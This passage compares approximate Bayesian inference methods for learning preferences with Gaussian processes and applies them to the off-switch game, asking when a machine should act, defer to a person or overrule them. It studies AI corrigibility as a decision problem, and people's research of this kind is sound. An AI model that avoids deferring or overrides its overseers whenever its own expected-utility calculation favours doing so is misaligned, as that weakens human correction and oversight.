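Benavoli and colleagues applied this check to simulated classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 observations, using chains of 3,100 draws and treating values above 1.2 as a failure. Linear elliptical slice sampling stayed below 1.2 at every size, while general elliptical slice sampling exceeded 1.2 with more than 2,500 observations. Many statisticians now use a much stricter limit of 1.01, so passing at 1.2 is fairly weak evidence of convergence. The check can also miss a peak that no chain has visited, but the probit posterior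 has only one peak when the hyperparameters are fixed, so the main danger here is that the chains move slowly.

Even with independent draws, a sampling estimate has random error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. After one choice of A with s² = 1, Φ(d) has a posterior standard deviation of 0.236, so an estimate of the next-choice probability from 2,000 independent draws has a standard error of 0.005. EP's error in the same prediction is 0.0016, and sampling needs about 22,000 draws to match it. Averaging over U exactly and sampling only y reduces that number to about 5,000. Sampling is therefore not necessarily more accurate than EP in an easy problem, but more computing time always reduces its error, while EP's error is fixed.

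### Sampling the hyperparameters

The calculations so far hold the length-scale and the prior variance fixed. A fully Bayesian analysis gives these hyperparameters a prior too and averages over their posterior. Averaging matters most when there are few comparisons.

Suppose the analyst considers s² = 1 and s² = 25 equally likely in the running example, and the person then chooses A twice. The marginal likelihood is 0.333 for s² = 1 and 0.456 for s² = 25. An analyst who maximises it picks s² = 25 and predicts a third choice of A with probability 0.951. This gives no weight to the smaller variance, even though two choices are far too little evidence to rule it out. Averaging over both values gives s² = 1 a weight of 42% and lowers the prediction to 0.866.

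*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) uses NUTS to sample the utilities and hyperparameters together. Its program adjusts five settings of a self-driving car's route planner by having a simulated passenger compare pairs of drives. The settings penalise strong acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration. For each joint draw, the program computes the Gaussian distribution of the utility of a new combination of settings and samples from it. The resulting samples therefore reflect uncertainty about both the values of the passenger's utility function and its smoothness.

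Two of their models also learned from numerical scores based on other people's driving. Before any comparisons, these models recommended settings about as good as those the model without scores found after 10 to 15. All the models sampled their hyperparameters, so the experiment does not measure how much that step helped. One of the two models that used scores gave less consistent results. Theiner and colleagues suspect that it had too little data to learn how closely the scores were related to the passenger's preferences, and sampling can represent this kind of uncertainty but not remove it.

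Joint sampling takes more computing time, because changing a hyperparameter changes K and Γ, and stored draws of y are then no longer valid. Most work on SkewGPs therefore still fixes the hyperparameters at a single estimate. Benavoli and Azzimonti choose them with a Laplace approximation in the error-free model and use exact sampling only afterwards. The earlier SkewGP papers divide the comparisons into b random blocks D₁, …, D_b, of 30 or 70 comparisons each, and maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood:

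p(D) ≥ Σᵢ p(Dᵢ) − (b − 1).

The bound is valid but often very loose. Two blocks with probability 0.01 each give a bound of −0.98, although a probability can't be negative. Since b does not depend on the hyperparameters, maximising the bound maximises the sum of the block probabilities, so the most predictable blocks have the most influence. The bound also doesn't account for how well one block predicts another. If each of two choices of A forms its own block, the bound is zero for every s², even though the true marginal likelihood depends on s². Larger blocks lose less of this information.

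Gessner and colleagues estimate the marginal likelihood by starting with looser constraints, such as yₖ > −3, and tightening them in stages so that about half of the draws from each stage satisfy the next stage's constraints. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate of the final region's probability, which is the marginal likelihood. A marginal likelihood of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs about 100 stages. Adding the logarithms of the fractions, instead of multiplying the fractions directly, keeps the computer from rounding the result to zero.

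### When the model is wrong

The posterior is exact only if the prior and the probit likelihood are right. With the wide prior, s² = 25, one choice of A leaves a 6.3% probability that the person values B more. If the person answers at random one time in ten, the correct probability is 10.7%. Perfect sampling from the probit model would still give 6.3%, an error of about four percentage points. EP's error on the original problem, where its Gaussian gave 10%, is about as large. When random answers are this common, a likelihood that allows for them can matter as much as the choice between EP and exact sampling.

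## Accuracy and computing time compared

Random answers and other faults in the model affect every method alike. To compare the methods themselves, we have to give them all the same prior and likelihood and measure how far their results are from the exact ones. We can do this in the running example without sampling, and a weak prior makes the differences easy to see.

### One choice under a weak prior

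Suppose that d has prior variance s² = 100 and the person chooses A once. Utility differences are then typically ten times as large as the noise, so the person rarely errs. Before any data, the person picks the worse option with probability arctan(1/s)/π, which is 25% for s² = 1, 6.3% for s² = 25 and 3.2% for s² = 100. By symmetry, this is also the probability that B is better after the person chooses A.

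The posterior mean and the probability of a second choice of A also have closed forms:

E[d | A] = √(2/π) s² / √(1 + s²), and P(A again | A) = ½ + arcsin( s²/(1 + s²) ) / π.

| After one choice of A, s² = 100 | Exact | EP | Laplace | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of d | 7.94 | 7.94 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Standard deviation | 6.08 | 6.08 | 3.86 | – |
| Probability that A is chosen again | 0.955 | 0.901 | 0.725 | 0.991 |
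| Probability that B is better | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.269 | – |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.372 | – |

The exact posterior is close to the right half of the prior, because the choice rules out nearly all values of d below zero but leaves open how far above zero d lies. The density peaks at 2.38, where Φ(d) is almost 1, and then falls off as slowly as the prior, so the mean is more than three times the mode.

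The Laplace approximation is centred too low and is too narrow. Its 90% interval for d, from −4.0 to 8.7, contains only 62% of the exact posterior probability. Its prediction of the next choice is nevertheless too cautious, because that prediction depends on the mean divided by √(1 + V), where V is the variance. The Laplace mean is less than a third of the exact mean, while √(1 + V) is about two thirds of its exact value, so the ratio is 0.60 instead of 1.29. The approximation can therefore understate the uncertainty about the utilities and still give underconfident predictions, which explains why some researchers call it too confident and others too cautious.

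EP has the right mean and standard deviation, and its 90% interval, from −2.1 to 17.9, contains 93% of the exact probability. But it has to fit a symmetric curve to a one-sided distribution, so it overestimates the probability that B is better by a factor of three and the probability that the person chooses B next by a factor of two.

The MAP estimate errs in the other direction and understates the chance of B fivefold.

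These errors can be compared by scoring each forecast in bits as 1 + log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened. A 50–50 forecast scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 1. Weighting each possible next choice by its exact probability, the exact prediction scores 0.74 bits on average, EP 0.71, MAP 0.68 and Laplace 0.47. The Laplace approximation predicts the next choice worse than the MAP estimate does, as it did with s² = 25.

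### Benchmarks against long sampling runs

With hundreds of observations there is no closed form, so researchers use long MCMC runs as the reference. The two main studies cover binary classification, which is relevant to preferences because comparing two options amounts to classifying the pair.

Kuss and Rasmussen used 200 radar returns from the ionosphere, which belong to two classes, and 767 scanned digits, each a 3 or a 5. For the radar data, they tried 441 combinations of prior variance and length-scale. For each combination, they computed the marginal likelihood and scored the predictions on separate test cases in bits, with zero as the score of a forecast based only on how common each class is.

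Kuss and Rasmussen used *annealed importance sampling* as their reference for the marginal likelihood. This method raises the likelihood to a power that grows from 0 to 1 in 8,000 steps, so that the distribution changes gradually from the prior to the posterior. At each step, the sampler draws a set of function values and multiplies their log likelihood by the increase in the power. The sum of these products estimates the log marginal likelihood. They combined three runs for each setting in the grid, for a total of more than ten million steps.

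EP's log marginal likelihoods were within about one unit of the sampler's, a difference attributed mainly to noise in the sampler. On the digits, the best log marginal likelihood was about −92 for both EP and the sampler, and about −100 for Laplace. EP's predictions were also as informative as the sampler's, peaking at about 0.89 bits on the digits, compared with 0.84 for Laplace.

Individual predictions could differ much more. For one training digit, EP put the probability of a particular class below 0.1%, while the Laplace approximation put it at 18%. The samples agreed closely with EP's distribution. The prior variance here was about 800 times the noise variance, so the posterior resembled the one in the weak-prior example.

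Kuss and Rasmussen then compared the complete procedures on six datasets. For each method, they chose the prior variance and length-scale that maximised that method's own marginal likelihood, then predicted the tenth of the data held out in each of ten rounds. They also included a support vector machine, converting its output to probabilities. The last column of the table below gives the root mean square of EP's fitted values in units of the noise, calculated from the vector lengths they report.

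| Dataset | Errors (%): Laplace, EP, SVM | Information (bits): Laplace, EP, SVM | Typical fitted value, EP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 22.8, 22.6, 23.0 | 0.252, 0.253, 0.232 | 1.8 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 0.804, 0.805, 0.795 | 3.4 |
| Ionosphere | 8.8, 8.0, 5.7 | 0.591, 0.661, 0.681 | 7.0 |
| Crabs | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.682, 0.908, 0.047 | 190 |
| Digits, 3 or 5 | 2.3, 2.2, 2.0 | 0.849, 0.902, 0.918 | 590 |
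| Sonar | 15.4, 13.9, 11.1 | 0.439, 0.537, 0.567 | 1,150 |

EP's error rate was never higher than Laplace's, and it was at most 1.5 percentage points lower. The difference is small because a predicted class depends only on the sign of the fitted value, which Laplace usually gets right even when the magnitude is far too small. The information scores differed more. EP and Laplace scored the same on the two datasets with small fitted values, where the posterior is nearly Gaussian, but EP scored clearly better on the other four.

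All three methods misclassified 2% of the crabs, but the information in their predictions ranged from 0.047 bits for the support vector machine to 0.908 bits. The support vector machine's score was low because it gave the wrong class a probability close to 1 for some crabs. Someone who needs only a ranking of options could use any of the three, but the choice of method matters if they also need to know how likely the ranking is to be right. Kuss and Rasmussen advise against the Laplace approximation whenever the probabilities matter.

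Three years later, Nickisch and Rasmussen widened the comparison to seven approximations. They combined six datasets, two likelihoods (probit and logit), and eight kernels into 96 trials. In each trial, they recorded the most information each method extracted at any setting on a 16 × 16 grid. The table shows five of the methods and MCMC.

| Method | Trials below the median information | Running time, Laplace = 1 |
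|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 54 | 1 |
| EP | 0 | 10 |
| Best Gaussian under KL(q‖p) | 0 | 150 |
| Variational bound on each likelihood factor | 15 | 8 |
| Mean-field | 48 | 4 |
| MCMC | – | over 500 |

EP and the Gaussian variational method were never below the median of the seven methods in accuracy, but the variational method took 15 times as long as EP. Maximising the variational method's lower bound on the marginal likelihood can also lead to settings that predict poorly, because the bound is loosest where the posterior is most skewed. The study found no reason to prefer either the probit or the logit likelihood for accuracy.

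These counts show the best each method could do, because its setting was chosen using results on the test cases. An analyst has to choose settings without seeing those cases. The counts also show how often a method fell behind the others, but not by how much.

The digit and crab datasets may exaggerate the differences between methods that would arise with human preferences. People seldom doubt whether an image shows a 3 or a 5, so the labels contain hardly any noise and favour a large prior variance. In the digit data, EP's marginal likelihood was highest at a setting where the posterior is far from Gaussian. People are unsure more often when they compare two holidays or two flats. The diabetes data, with an error rate above 20%, may resemble human preferences more closely, and on them the choice of method made no practical difference.

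### The prior variance changes the comparison

How badly the Laplace approximation performs depends on how the prior variance is set. In one set of results on the digits, Nickisch and Rasmussen fixed the prior standard deviation of the function at about 55, in the units of the logit model. The Laplace approximation made only 16 errors on 773 test digits but scored 0.25 bits. In Kuss and Rasmussen's experiment, which used the approximation itself to choose the settings, it scored 0.849 bits.

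This is because the errors in its marginal likelihood lead it to select smaller prior variances, as the running example showed, and its posterior is more accurate when the prior variance is smaller. The errors in the marginal likelihood therefore partly offset those in the posterior, unless the analyst fixes a wide prior by hand or takes the prior variance from another method.

However, the Laplace approximation can be inaccurate. In a one-dimensional test, Kuss and Rasmussen placed one class around 0 and the other around −6 and 2, and used the settings that maximised the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood. Near −6, where all the observations belonged to one class, Laplace's predicted probability was still far too close to 0.5. EP's prediction was closer to the true probability.

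EP's more accurate marginal likelihood can make the prior variance hard to fit. If a person never contradicts themselves, many prior variances explain the choices about equally well, because multiplying every utility by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Once the noise is negligible, the share of the prior consistent with the choices no longer depends on the prior variance, and EP correctly gives a nearly flat marginal likelihood. An optimisation routine can then move to enormous variances and run into numerical errors, so Kuss and Rasmussen suggest capping the variance at about 100,000. This flatness probably explains fitted values of several hundred in their table. Such large values do little harm to the predictions, since Φ(10) and Φ(1,000) are both practically 1.

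Some programs fit the posterior with EP but choose the hyperparameters by maximising a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. For any Gaussian q, this bound is the average under q of log(prior × likelihood / q). Kuss and Rasmussen found that, on both the radar returns and the digits, the bound behaved more like Laplace's estimate than EP's own, and the hyperparameters that maximised it gave worse predictions. EP's direct estimate also takes less computation, so there is little reason to use the bound unless the program fits only a subset of the data.

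### Two examples with preferences

Benavoli and colleagues compared the methods on preference data in the paper that extends SkewGPs to mixed data. They used a utility function with several peaks, cos(5x) + exp(−x²/2), to generate 45 comparisons between 25 points from −2.6 to 2.6. Laplace, EP and the exact SkewGP had the same prior, a Gaussian process with a variance of 50 and a length-scale of 0.33, so any differences between their posteriors came from the approximations or from sampling error in the SkewGP results.

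They examined how far the utility of each point falls below that of x = 0.05, the best point in the data. The exact posterior for these differences was strongly skewed, and neither Gaussian approximation fitted it well. They concluded that Laplace tends to understate the uncertainty and EP to overstate it, and that the means can also differ substantially.

Several features of the example favour skew. If the answers always follow the function, the best point wins every comparison it is in, so the data set a lower limit on its lead over the other points but no upper limit. The prior is also wide. If a comparison has noise with standard deviation 1, the utility difference between two points one unit apart has a prior variance of 99, almost the same as in the weak-prior example. For points only 0.1 apart, the variance is 4.5, because the kernel makes their utilities similar. The prior variance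 was also the same for all methods, so a smaller one could not be used to compensate in the Laplace approximation.

Part of EP's apparent excess uncertainty may come from approximating a skewed posterior with a symmetric distribution. EP's variance is exactly right with one choice, and slightly too small with two choices of A and s² = 1. But even with the right variance, a symmetric interval extends too far on the side where the posterior has a short tail. In the weak-prior example, EP's 90% interval reaches down to −2.1, although the exact probability that d is below −2.1 is less than one in a thousand.

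The other example combined numerical measurements of a function for x below 2.5 with 30 comparisons for x above 2.5. The prior variance was a thousand times the noise variance. Where there were measurements, all three methods gave the same result, because measurements with normal noise give an exactly Gaussian posterior. Where there were only comparisons, Laplace put the mean far too low and missed much of the plausible range, while EP covered the long tail with a large variance. The same posterior can thus be nearly Gaussian for some options and strongly skewed for others.

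These examples show that errors of this kind can occur in preference learning, but not how often. The developers of the SkewGP designed them, and each uses a single simulated function. In their earlier work on classification, Benavoli and colleagues report that a SkewGP classifier outperformed Gaussian process classifiers based on Laplace or EP. Some of the improvement may come from the skewed prior that paper also introduces, which is more flexible than a Gaussian one.

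By contrast, in the tennis study by Birlutiu and Heskes, where players often beat one another, EP and Laplace almost always predicted the same winner.

### Computing time

Published timings differ on how much longer EP takes than Laplace. Kuss and Rasmussen found that both needed a few minutes for several hundred observations, while a single marginal likelihood estimate from annealed importance sampling could take several hours. Nickisch and Rasmussen found that EP took ten times as long as Laplace. Their figure averages over many settings and includes the logit likelihood, for which EP has to compute moments numerically. They warn that it also depends on their MATLAB code and on when each program stops iterating.

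If each of n observations has its own unknown, a Newton step and an EP pass both take on the order of n³ operations, so the two methods need a similar amount of arithmetic. But numerical software usually handles one large matrix operation much faster than many small updates, which is probably part of why EP takes longer to run.

Benavoli and colleagues timed five methods on the classification problems from their convergence check, which had 1,000 to 4,500 observations. They averaged the times over three datasets at each size and drew 3,100 samples with each of the three sampling methods. Laplace was the fastest and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the slowest. Above about 2,200 observations, SkewGP sampling by linear elliptical slice sampling was faster than both EP and general elliptical slice sampling.

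Surprisingly, 3,100 draws from the exact posterior can take less time than one Gaussian approximation. This seems to conflict with the later paper on AI safety, in which Benavoli and colleagues rank the methods for a small preference dataset, from least to most computation, as MAP, Laplace, EP and SkewGP. They give no timings, but a rough count of operations supports their ranking and also explains the result of the timing test.

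For m comparisons and n unknown utilities, an EP pass takes about mn² operations, and five passes are usually enough. The SkewGP sampler factorises an m × m matrix once, which takes about m³ operations, and each draw then takes about m² more. The totals below ignore constant factors.

| Data | EP, five passes | SkewGP sampler, 3,100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 options, 200 comparisons | 2.5 million | 130 million |
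| 50 options, 3,000 comparisons | 38 million | 55 billion |
| 3,000 observations, each with its own unknown | 135 billion | 55 billion |

With a small dataset, the 3,100 draws account for most of the sampler's work, and EP needs about a fiftieth as many operations. With thousands of classification observations, the cubic terms account for most of the work, and EP repeats its cubic computation on every pass while the sampler does only one. The two operation counts are equal at about 800 observations, while the running times in the timing test were equal at 2,200. The agreement is reasonable, since the counts ignore constant factors and differences between programs. Benavoli and colleagues ran Laplace and EP in one software package, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and general elliptical slice sampling in another, and the SkewGP sampler in their own code.

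The middle row of the table shows the usual situation in preference learning, where people compare a limited set of options many times. In this situation, more comparisons make the SkewGP sampler much slower but slow EP only slightly, so the result for more than 2,200 observations does not apply.

For exact sampling with many comparisons of few options, an analyst can instead use Albert and Chib's Gibbs sampler. It works with the n × n matrix and takes roughly n² + 4m operations per draw. With 50 options and 3,000 comparisons, 3,100 draws take about 45 million operations. Its successive draws are more strongly correlated, but twenty times as many would still take less than a billion operations.

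For small problems, these differences hardly matter in a single fit. A laptop that performs a billion operations a second would need a few milliseconds for EP in the first row and about a tenth of a second for the sampler. The time becomes noticeable when a program refits the model after every answer while the person waits, or when it searches over hyperparameters. At a tenth of a second per fit, the sampler would need almost a minute to search a grid of 441 settings like Kuss and Rasmussen's. The timing test left out this search and gave every method the true hyperparameters.

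Reusing the sampler's stored draws makes up for some of this time. Benavoli and colleagues contrast this with a variational method for SkewGPs, which can handle larger datasets but approximates one particular expectation, so it must be run again for a different one.

### When the methods agree

In the running example, how closely the methods agree after one choice depends only on the prior variance s², measured in units of the noise. The table gives the probability that B is better after the person has chosen A once. Each exact value is also the probability, before any data, that the person will choose the worse option, so an analyst can judge which row applies from how consistently the person chooses.

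| s² | Exact | EP | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.351 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.205 |
| 25 | 0.063 | 0.105 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.269 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

If the person picks the worse option a quarter of the time, both approximations are within two percentage points of the exact answer. At 15%, EP is still within one point, but Laplace is off by almost six. As the prior widens further, EP's probability settles at about 9%, because a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as half a bell curve always has that much probability below zero. Laplace's probability rises towards one half because the centre of its Gaussian barely moves while the spread keeps growing, so the choice eventually has almost no effect on the approximation.

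The benchmarks give a similar limit. Kuss and Rasmussen found that EP and Laplace gave very similar results when the prior variance was below roughly 1. In *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, a shorter account of the same research, they put the limit at about 2.7. They explain that a likelihood with this much noise only reduces the weight of one tail of the prior, whereas under a wide prior it cuts the tail off. Nickisch and Rasmussen also conclude that the choice of method is not crucial when the labels are very noisy.

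Even with a large v in the kernel, s² can be small for the comparisons people actually make, because the prior variance of a difference is small when the two options are similar. Comparisons between similar options, such as two drafts of the same letter, may therefore give a nearly Gaussian posterior even when comparisons between very different options would not.

More comparisons bring the methods' results closer together only if they bound each utility difference from above and below, as when A was chosen in 70 of 100 comparisons. An option that has won every comparison still has a skewed posterior, and it may be the option the analyst cares about most, as in the example with 45 comparisons.

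The methods also tend to agree when only the predicted winner matters, as the similar error rates in the benchmarks showed.

The probabilities can also matter when a machine acts on a person's behalf. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 30 noisy comparisons, with random prior variances and length-scales, and had a machine decide whether to act, do nothing or defer to the person. Laplace, EP and the SkewGP led to similar decisions, and the SkewGP's were closest to optimal, but a machine that used the MAP estimate never deferred.

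## Acting or asking: how uncertainty changes a decision

For many decisions, it does no harm if a machine never defers. Suppose it must choose once from a fixed list of options and can't learn anything more first. Each option's expected utility is its posterior mean, so the best choice is the option with the highest mean, however uncertain its utility is.

The same holds for an agent that acts over many steps, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result about the mean reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) stresses the condition that the agent can't learn more about the reward along the way.

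Even when a decision needs no measure of uncertainty, the machine still needs the right posterior mean. In the running example with s² = 25, the person has chosen A over B once. If we add an option C that is worth exactly 3 units more than B, A is the best choice by 0.91, because the posterior mean puts A 3.91 above B. The MAP estimate puts A only 1.85 above B, so a machine that uses it picks C. The Laplace approximation has the same centre and also leads to C, while EP leads to A.

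Other tasks use more of the posterior. Plummer (2026) compares several in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* by their *regret*, the extra expected loss from not taking the best action. If a machine reports a utility and its loss is the squared error, the regret of reporting a is (a − m)², where m is the posterior mean, so it needs only the mean. If the loss is greater for overestimates than for underestimates, the best report is a quantile below the median, which depends on the posterior's spread and skew. If the machine predicts which of two options the person will choose, predicting the less likely one has a regret of |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of either choice, so the regret is only 0.02 when p = 0.51.

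### The off-switch game

Uncertainty matters much more when the machine can consult the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in a game with one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the person is U. It aims to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows U. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (which has utility 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

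If the person never errs, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never below the larger of E[U] and 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. For example, if its belief is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1, the expected value is 0.698 for waiting and 0.5 for acting. The person's decision reveals the sign of U without any loss of utility, and information obtained this way can't lower the expected value of a decision.

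The argument fails if the robot models the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike. Waiting then yields an average of E[U] and 0, which can't beat the larger of the two. Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance V, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two actions, is

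gain = V · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The paper's example of a negative gain is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

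### The assistance game

The off-switch game takes the robot's belief as given. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated it as a game in which chance decides whether the robot is uncertain and whether the person is rational. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational person in this version unrealistically minimises utility, and that the robot never learns from the person's preferences. In their own four-step game, first set out in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot's belief is a posterior computed from choice data.

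1. The person, whose utility function comes from a Gaussian process prior, sends the machine a set of noisy comparisons.
2. The machine computes its posterior and considers a new option x as a replacement for the status quo o.
3. It adopts x, does nothing, or defers.
4. If it defers, the person chooses between x and o, again with noise.

Adopting x has expected payoff μ(x), its posterior mean, and doing nothing has μ(o). Let m = μ(x) − μ(o), let V be the posterior variance of the utility difference, and let σ² be the variance of the noise on each utility. Their formula for deferring then simplifies to

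μ(o) + m Φ( m/√(V + 2σ²) ) + V/√(V + 2σ²) · φ( m/√(V + 2σ²) ).

The middle term is the mean difference times the probability that the person picks x. The last term is the benefit from the person's tendency to pick x when x is better.

A machine without uncertainty has V = 0, so the last term vanishes and leaves an average of μ(x) and μ(o) with positive weight on both. This average can't exceed the larger of the two, so the machine never gains by deferring to a person who chooses noisily. This holds even if the machine is wrong about the utilities, because the proof requires only that its belief is a single point. If the person never errs, deferring is at least as good as either alternative, as in the off-switch game. If the person errs and the machine is uncertain, whether deferring is better depends on the numbers.

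Suppose the status quo is worth exactly 0, the new option has posterior mean 0.5, and σ² = 1. The noise in a comparison then has variance 2, twice as much as in the running example.

| Posterior variance V | Acting | Deferring to this person | Deferring to someone who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.319 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.432 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.528 | 0.698 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.686 | 0.849 |
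| 4 | 0.5 | 0.928 | 1.073 |

If the correct variance is 1, the machine should defer. If an approximation halves the variance, the machine calculates the value of deferring as 0.432 and acts instead. The decision changes at a variance of about 0.85, so understating the variance by just over 15% makes the machine act when it should defer, even though the mean is correct.

### What a refusal would reveal

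When m is positive, deferring differs from acting only if the person rejects x, so the gain from deferring is the probability of a rejection times the amount by which o would then be expected to beat x. Deferring is better exactly when a rejection would push the posterior mean of the difference below zero.

With V = 1, the person rejects x with probability 0.39, and a rejection lowers the mean utility of x from 0.5 to −0.07, so the machine should obey. With V = 0.5, a rejection lowers the mean only to 0.18. Because this is still positive, the machine would do better to overrule the person, but it can't do so once it has deferred. It should therefore act at once instead of deferring.

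In the running example, suppose the person has chosen A once and the machine, using the exact posterior, can either provide A or defer by letting the person choose again. If the person then picks B, each option has been chosen once and the mean difference is zero. Deferring is therefore worth as much as acting, whatever the prior variance. After two choices of A, a single choice of B would still leave A ahead, so deferring is worse than acting. The table gives the gain from deferring as calculated by each method.

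| Choices so far | s² | Exact | EP | Laplace | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.014 | −0.155 |
| A twice | 1 | −0.074 | −0.070 | −0.064 | −0.170 |
| A once | 25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.226 | −0.059 |
| A twice | 25 | −0.023 | 0.040 | 0.118 | −0.036 |

With s² = 1, every method leads to an optimal action. In the last row, EP and Laplace both wrongly favour asking again, while the MAP machine correctly acts. The gain from asking depends on the probability that B is better, which a symmetric Gaussian overestimates under a wide prior. Matching the mean and variance is therefore enough for choosing among fixed options, but not always for deciding whether to defer.

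The mistake in the last row loses 0.023 units, which is small compared with the 4.29 units by which A is better than B on average. These cases also favour acting because the machine has direct answers about the same pair. Deferring is more useful when the machine's estimate for a pair comes mainly from its prior or from comparisons of other options.

### A thousand simulated datasets

Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets to test the four inference methods on these less direct pairs. They drew each utility function from a zero-mean Gaussian process and generated the comparisons with σ = 1. Because the MAP machine never deferred, while the other three methods led to similar decisions, they conclude that approximate Bayesian inference is better than ignoring uncertainty.

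The MAP result follows from the paper's proposition, so the simulation could not have produced a different one. The real finding is that the other three methods gave similar results. This agrees with the classification benchmarks, where the methods gave much the same answers when the noise was substantial. But the results are percentages of decisions, so they don't show whether the methods defer in the same cases or how much utility the wrong decisions lose.

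In the worked example, if the machine believes the variance is 0.5 when it is actually 1, it acts when it should defer and loses 0.028. If it believes the variance is 1 when it is actually 0.5, it defers when it should act and loses 0.068. Plummer calls an approximate posterior adequate if the action it leads to has a regret below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the approximation that understates the variance is adequate here, although each leads to one wrong decision.

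Exaggerating a robot's uncertainty can therefore make it serve the person less well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the average utility a robot produces when its designer sets its variance too high or too low, and found that utility was highest at the variance of the true posterior. Raising the variance further made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

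### When the person does not fit the model

The simulated people made exactly the kind of errors that the machine's likelihood assumed. Suppose instead that in the worked example, with V = 1, the noise on each utility has variance 4 while the machine assumes 1. The machine calculates an expected utility of 0.528 from deferring, so it defers, but the person's choices yield only 0.414. This is 0.086 less than acting would yield, a loss three times that from halving the posterior variance. A wrong estimate of the person's reliability can therefore matter more than the choice of inference method.

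Noise can also vary from one pair of options to another. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utilities who has to pick one option even when each is better in a different respect. Suppose x is 3 units better than o on comfort and 2 units worse on cost. The person gives comfort and cost equal weight on average, but the weight on comfort varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average x is better by 0.5, and the person picks it 84% of the time. If x were better by 0.5 in both respects, the person would always pick it.

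A probit model with constant noise treats easy pairs and pairs with a trade-off alike. It will underestimate the person's reliability on the first or overestimate it on the second, and so the machine will defer in the wrong places. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and learning several utility functions instead of one. This requires more data, and they expect the greater uncertainty to make the machine defer more often.

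The analysis also covers a person who makes no random errors but can't tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than σ. Similarly, a machine without uncertainty should not defer to this person when the difference is less than σ.

Another assumption is that the person and the machine share a prior. In the first version of the paper, Benavoli and colleagues call this unlikely in real applications. They suggest looking for priors that favour deferring when the stakes are high. Such a prior would trade some expected utility for supervision, much as the inflated variance does in the off-switch game.

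### A deferral rule for a point estimate

The proposition applies to a machine that treats its estimate as certain and maximises expected utility. A developer can keep the MAP estimate and add a separate rule for when to ask.

Deferring whenever the estimated difference is below a fixed threshold works only if the machine is about equally uncertain about every pair. Otherwise, it will ask too often about familiar options and too rarely about unfamiliar ones. In the worked example, if the estimates equalled the posterior means and every difference had posterior variance 1, this rule would be optimal with a threshold of 0.59. If the variance were 0.5, the right threshold would be 0.29.

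Under a better rule, the program adds an imaginary comparison in which the person rejects the proposed option, refits the MAP estimate, and defers if the estimate changes sign. In the running example, this gives the right answer for any prior variance. After one choice of A, an imaginary choice of B brings the estimate to exactly zero, which is a tie. After two choices of A, the estimate stays positive, so the program acts. The Gaussian approximations got one of these cases wrong.

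In larger problems the mode and the mean can have different signs, so the rule is only approximate. It doesn't contradict the proposition, because it still uses information about uncertainty. How far the estimate moves after one more answer depends on the curvature of the log posterior, which the Laplace approximation turns into a variance. The rule avoids computing a covariance matrix but needs an extra fit for each proposed option. A few Newton steps from the old peak would be enough for a small Gaussian process, but each extra fit could take far too long for a large neural network.

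### The cost of asking

The analysis so far assumes that getting an answer from the person doesn't reduce utility. If each message does reduce it, a machine without uncertainty never defers, even to a person who never errs, because it expects to learn nothing from the answer. An uncertain machine defers only if the gain from deferring exceeds the loss from the message. The loss from comparisons the person has already sent doesn't affect this decision, since it is the same whatever the machine does next.

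In the worked example with V = 1, the gain from asking is 0.028, so even a small penalty for asking makes acting the better choice. If the person never erred, the gain would be up to 0.198. With a penalty of 0.1, the machine should defer to the noisy person only if the posterior variance exceeds 1.43, compared with 0.85 when there is no penalty.

Benavoli and colleagues make the penalty for asking proportional to the absolute utility of the status quo, so that it has the same units as the other payoffs. The penalty therefore disappears if the status quo is worth exactly 0, as in the worked example, and grows if the analyst adds a constant to every utility. Since choices don't determine the zero point of utility, whether the machine asks would depend on an arbitrary convention. A fixed penalty in units of the person's noise avoids this.

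Questions take up a person's time and attention, and a machine whose objective ignores this will ask about trivial differences. This is a problem with the advice that a person who values supervision should not penalise the machine for sending messages. Someone who values supervision for its own sake could instead count it as a benefit, which would offset part of the penalty.

### Deferring for other reasons

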